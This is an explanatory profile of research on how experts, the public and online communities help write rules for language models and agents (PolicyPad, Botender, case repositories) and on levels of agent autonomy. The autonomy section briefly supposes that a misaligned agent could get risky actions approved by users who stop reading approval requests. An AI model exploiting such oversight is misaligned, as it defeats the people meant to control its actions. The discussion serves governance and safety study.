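Large language models (LLMs) are AI models, trained on text, that can follow instructions, write and classify. At the companies that develop them, much like at the platforms Zhang had studied, staff write rules for millions of people. These rules cover the answers people get from the models. Since 2023, Zhang has worked on ways for experts, the public and online communities to help write them.

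AI alignment means making an AI system behave according to the intentions or values of the people it should serve. One tool for this is an LLM policy, a set of written rules for how a language model should respond in a given domain. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are broad examples. Feng, Kuo and colleagues noted in *PolicyPad* (2025) that model developers write most policies themselves, often without advice from domain experts.

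### Judged cases as a complement to principles

Zhang's first project on AI rules received a grant from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme. With Cheong, the attorney King Xia and others, she proposed that models should draw on judged examples, much as courts draw on precedents. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build a collection of such examples and reports a trial of the early steps on requests for legal advice.

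The researchers started with 33 questions, many of them from Reddit's legal advice forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company who sells user data and runs advertisements asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

In August 2023, 20 legal experts discussed the questions in six online workshops. Most were lawyers in the United States or the United Kingdom, and two were law students. For each question, they considered five kinds of reply: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer that cites laws, and a follow-up question. They picked the replies they would have no concerns about showing to a member of the public, then explained which facts their choices depended on. For the game company, these facts included where it operates, whether children play, what data it collects and whether its advertisers collect data too.

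GPT-4 then wrote new cases by changing one of these facts at a time. When the researchers asked for three variations on the advertisers' role, it wrote one case in which advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect data but don't share it, and one in which they share it with the company.

In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate each reply is and how likely it is to harm them or others who ask the same question. They can also correct cases that make no sense. A model could then answer a new question by finding similar cases and following the judgements on them. The collection of cases is separate from the model, so a developer could use it with several models, and another community could build its own.

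Feng and colleagues wanted cases to supplement written principles. A principle such as "be helpful and harmless" applies to questions that nobody has judged, but it does not settle what to do when helping one person might hurt another. A judged case settles one such conflict in detail. Disagreement between a principle and a judgement can also be useful, because people can revise either one until they fit together, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The researchers acknowledged that case law is mainly a Western practice. They reported no results from the public ratings and did not test whether the repository improves a model's answers.

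*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) takes the comparison with courts further. Caputo, a researcher on law and AI at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, likens Anthropic's training on written principles to Ronald Dworkin's view that judges interpret the law in light of principles, and case-based alignment to Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy. Caputo cites the Washington paper as an example of alignment researchers "doing deep work in jurisprudence" and recommends a more sophisticated combination of rules and cases. Caputo wrote the essay in spring 2024 and discloses a collaboration with the Washington team that began later.

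Caputo's description of judging also suggests a limit to the method. Precedents sometimes support several rules equally well, and the judge then has to choose on grounds such as justice or policy. A model with a case repository would face the same choice, so it would still need principles, and someone would have to decide whose to use.

Different groups may also want different answers to the same question. A developer can steer a model without retraining it by adding a few example questions and answers to its instructions, and software usually picks the examples most similar to the new question. Choosing by similarity alone ignores the possibility that two groups agree about one example and disagree sharply about another. *SPICA* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which Zhang co-wrote, adds information about each group's values to the search. The system chooses examples for a particular group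 from a bank of scenarios and puts them into the model's prompt. In a test with 544 people from four demographic groups, this method retrieved examples that matched the groups' preferences more closely. It still assumes that members of a demographic group share the same preferences, so it doesn't help those who disagree with their group.

### PolicyPad: testing rules while writing them

From January to April 2024, members of Zhang's team joined OpenAI in 19 workshops where nine mental health experts drafted rules for how a model should answer users in distress. The experts discussed example conversations and voted on rules in a shared spreadsheet. They had no model that followed their rules, so they could not see what effect a rule would have. One expert warned that a rule that sounded good might have unexpected consequences. The experts also spent a lot of time on wording.

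PolicyPad lets a group write a policy and try it out in the same window. Suppose financial advisers want a chatbot to be more careful. They read a few sample conversations, and one adviser adds a rule that the model must disclose its limits early. Each adviser can then regenerate the model's replies in a private sidebar or continue a conversation to look for weaknesses. If a reply is still too confident, someone can bring it into the shared document for the group to rewrite. A second model compares the two versions and suggests a rule that would have produced the better one. When the group saves the policy, PolicyPad updates the replies in every sample conversation and flags any drafting guidelines the policy doesn't meet.

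Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with 10 mental health experts and 12 legal experts, in eight groups of two to four. Five of the mental health experts had taken part in the OpenAI workshops. Each group wrote one part of a policy in PolicyPad and another in a simpler version, with 25 minutes for each. The simpler version had the same editor and a chatbot that followed the draft policy, but no built-in conversations, shared rewriting or automatic checks. The chatbot in both versions ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

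The researchers then compared the experts' rules with the Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and principles from earlier workshops with legal experts. They counted 40 of the rules from PolicyPad (51.9%) as new, compared with ten from the simpler version (18.2%). One legal group wanted the model to answer questions about what a user *can* do but refer the user to a lawyer for questions about what they *should* do. Another wanted it to ask where the user lives before giving a full answer. A mental health group asked for crisis information to be short and direct.

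The difference is large, but it depends on which rules were judged new. GPT-4.1 first discarded any rule that it did not classify as new under three different prompts. Two members of the research team then judged the rest, and their agreement before discussion was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement). PolicyPad also suggested rules based on the experts' rewritten replies, and the experts accepted every one, so the count does not separate their ideas from the model's. Anthropic replaced its constitution in January 2026, so some of these rules may no longer be new.

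Experts from other groups in the same field gave policies from both versions a median of 4 out of 5 for covering important considerations, and the same median for how much they agreed with the policies. With so few policies, the study could have missed a modest difference in quality.

The experts rarely challenged each other within a group, perhaps out of politeness, but the groups reached different conclusions. Legal groups disagreed about whether a model should suggest actions to the user, a practice that the lawyers in an earlier study by Cheong, Zhang and others had unanimously criticised. Some also doubted that lawyers' professional rules should apply to AI at all. One expert pointed out that if they did, the model could not even begin to suggest answers.

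PolicyPad has no procedure for settling such disagreements between groups. The researchers suggest that local assemblies could pass their results up to a national one. Developers would still decide which rules to adopt.

### Botender: communities that design their own bots

Many groups on Discord, a chat platform, use bots to welcome newcomers, answer questions or warn people about bad language. Most of these bots come from outside developers who do not know the group. *Botender* (Kuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets members design a bot together in plain English, so a community can deploy its own rules without the programming requirement that limited PolicyKit. Tzu-Sheng Kuo of Carnegie Mellon led the project, and Zhang was one of seven authors.

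A member proposes a task by describing when the bot should act and what it should do. For instance, when someone posts an advertisement in the wrong channel, the bot might direct them to the right one. GPT-4.1 then searches the instructions for ambiguous phrases, overly narrow wording and possible side effects on the community. It writes messages that might expose these problems and runs the bot on them. Botender shows members five of the resulting exchanges, which they can vote on and discuss. They can edit the task and test it again, and by default they need three votes to put it into use.

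To test these generated cases, Kuo and colleagues recruited 90 people with experience of online communities. Each compared five cases from Botender with five ordinary test cases for the same bot, without knowing which were which. Most thought Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the instructions. Botender's cases also scored higher individually on this question (4.1 against 3.5 on average) and on whether people might disagree about the bot's reply (3.9 against 3.2).

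Thirty-one people then used Botender for five days on six Discord servers, including those of a group of friends, a research lab and an indie band's fans. They deployed 69 tasks. Members of one group proposed a bot that would jokingly gaslight people, but hesitated to approve it after seeing its replies dismiss people's feelings. Another group argued about a task that mentioned religion, then accepted it after seeing examples of the bot handling the subject appropriately.

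Participants made 59% of their edits in response to specific cases and 37% in response to general issues. Botender generated 95% of the 800 cases they saved. These figures partly reflect the study's rules. Each participant had to create or edit a proposal every day, and Botender required a vote on at least one case before anyone could save an edit. Each participant also received $100. All but one wanted to keep using Botender, but the study did not check whether they did.

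Botender also does not settle who should represent a community. The largest server belonged to a student organisation with 429 members, but only six of them designed its bot. Smaller groups reported less disagreement, and a member of the band's server said its members all thought alike. The bots could answer only one message at a time and did not remember the conversation, so the study provides little evidence about how communities would manage more capable agents.

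### Five levels of autonomy

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, but the term has no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that researchers use it for systems with very different abilities. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) classified agents by how much they involve their users. They argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy and need not let it rise whenever the model improves.

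They illustrate the levels with one agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and request are the same at every level.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plans and directs all the work |
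| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and takes over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | Does most of the work and asks which literature to explore | Gives feedback or pauses the agent, but cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, but asks for passwords or approval of the report's format | Approves, rejects or removes obstacles |
| 5 | Observer | Researches and writes the whole report without asking | Reads the activity log or switches the agent off |

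Autonomy in this sense is also different from the range of things an agent can do. An agent with only a calculator could run all day without supervision, while one with access to the web might ask for approval before every step.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, put more weight on what an agent can do, though their autonomy scale also refers to human oversight. They rate an agent's autonomy, its effect on its surroundings, the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can handle. An agent that controls physical equipment, for example, scores higher for its effects than one that can make the same degree of change only in a simulation. A regulator would need to know both the user's role and the agent's abilities, because how often someone checks an agent's work can't be inferred from how much damage it could do, or vice versa.

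Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent is contained, reliably aligned and limited in its capabilities. Feng, McDonald and Zhang largely agree. They think the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development can be justified in closed environments such as simulations.

At their fourth level, users only approve requests and may stop reading them. A misaligned agent could use this to get risky actions approved. The essay leaves open how to prevent this.

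### Cocoa: sharing a research task with an agent

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), presented at CHI 2026, is an example of the second level. The team built an agent into a document editor for researchers. They began by interviewing nine PhD students, who wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said that reading and trying things out produced ideas, so the process was as helpful as the result.

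A researcher highlights a question in her notes, such as how agents might ask people for feedback, and the agent proposes several plans. She picks one and divides the steps, assigning the broad literature search to the agent and the choice of a few key starting papers to herself. The agent works until it reaches one of her steps, then waits. She can remove irrelevant papers from its results, add ones it missed and run a step again. If she changes the plan so much that later steps no longer make sense, the agent replaces them. The designers took this mix of planning and doing from computational notebooks, in which data scientists run a piece of code, look at the output and decide what to change.

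Between October and December 2024, 16 computer science researchers, 14 of them PhD students, tried Cocoa on open questions from their own projects, and each worked on a second question with an ordinary chatbot beside the same editor. Both systems ran on GPT-4o with the same tools for searching scientific papers. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer and about as easy to use. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that a chatbot with an editable plan would have been another strong comparison. Without one, they could not tell how much of the benefit came from sharing the work at every stage. In a separate trial, seven researchers used Cocoa in their daily work for a week and valued being able to divide tasks explicitly between themselves and the agent.

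Agents have improved greatly since then, and by late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A current agent would probably make fewer of the mistakes that Cocoa's users had to correct, so researchers might hand more steps over to it. The students' other reason for staying involved would still apply, because someone who reads papers to get ideas loses something when an agent reads them instead, even if its summary is perfect.

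### Positions on AI governance

Zhang's most direct proposals for governing AI agents appear in the essay on autonomy that she wrote with Feng and McDonald. The three call for certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent, with evidence of how it behaves, to an outside body such as a government institute or a non-profit. That body would test the agent and issue the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

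To measure an agent's level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues suggest that testers first run the agent without help, then let a user do more and more until the agent reaches a set success rate. This makes the level depend partly on ability, which they had separated from autonomy. An agent could receive the same level whether it needs help because its designers made it ask or because it is bad at the task. Feng and colleagues have not tried out either the test or the certificates.

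They also criticise the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which use an agent's ability to complete certain tasks on its own as a sign of danger. Such a framework might rate an agent that can earn money only after a user clicks "approve" as safer than one that can do so without help, but the authors argue that the risks are similar if approval is that easy.

In *PolicyPad*, Zhang and her co-authors address a different concern, that experts who help write a model's rules could be training a cheaper replacement for themselves. They argue that taking part also gives experts a way to stop the model from imitating them, and several groups in the study wrote rules against such imitation.

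In their essay, Feng, McDonald and Zhang discuss harms ranging from scams and leaked data to the loss of human skills and the gradual disempowerment of society. They do not estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and readers cannot infer Zhang's view on that question from the essay.
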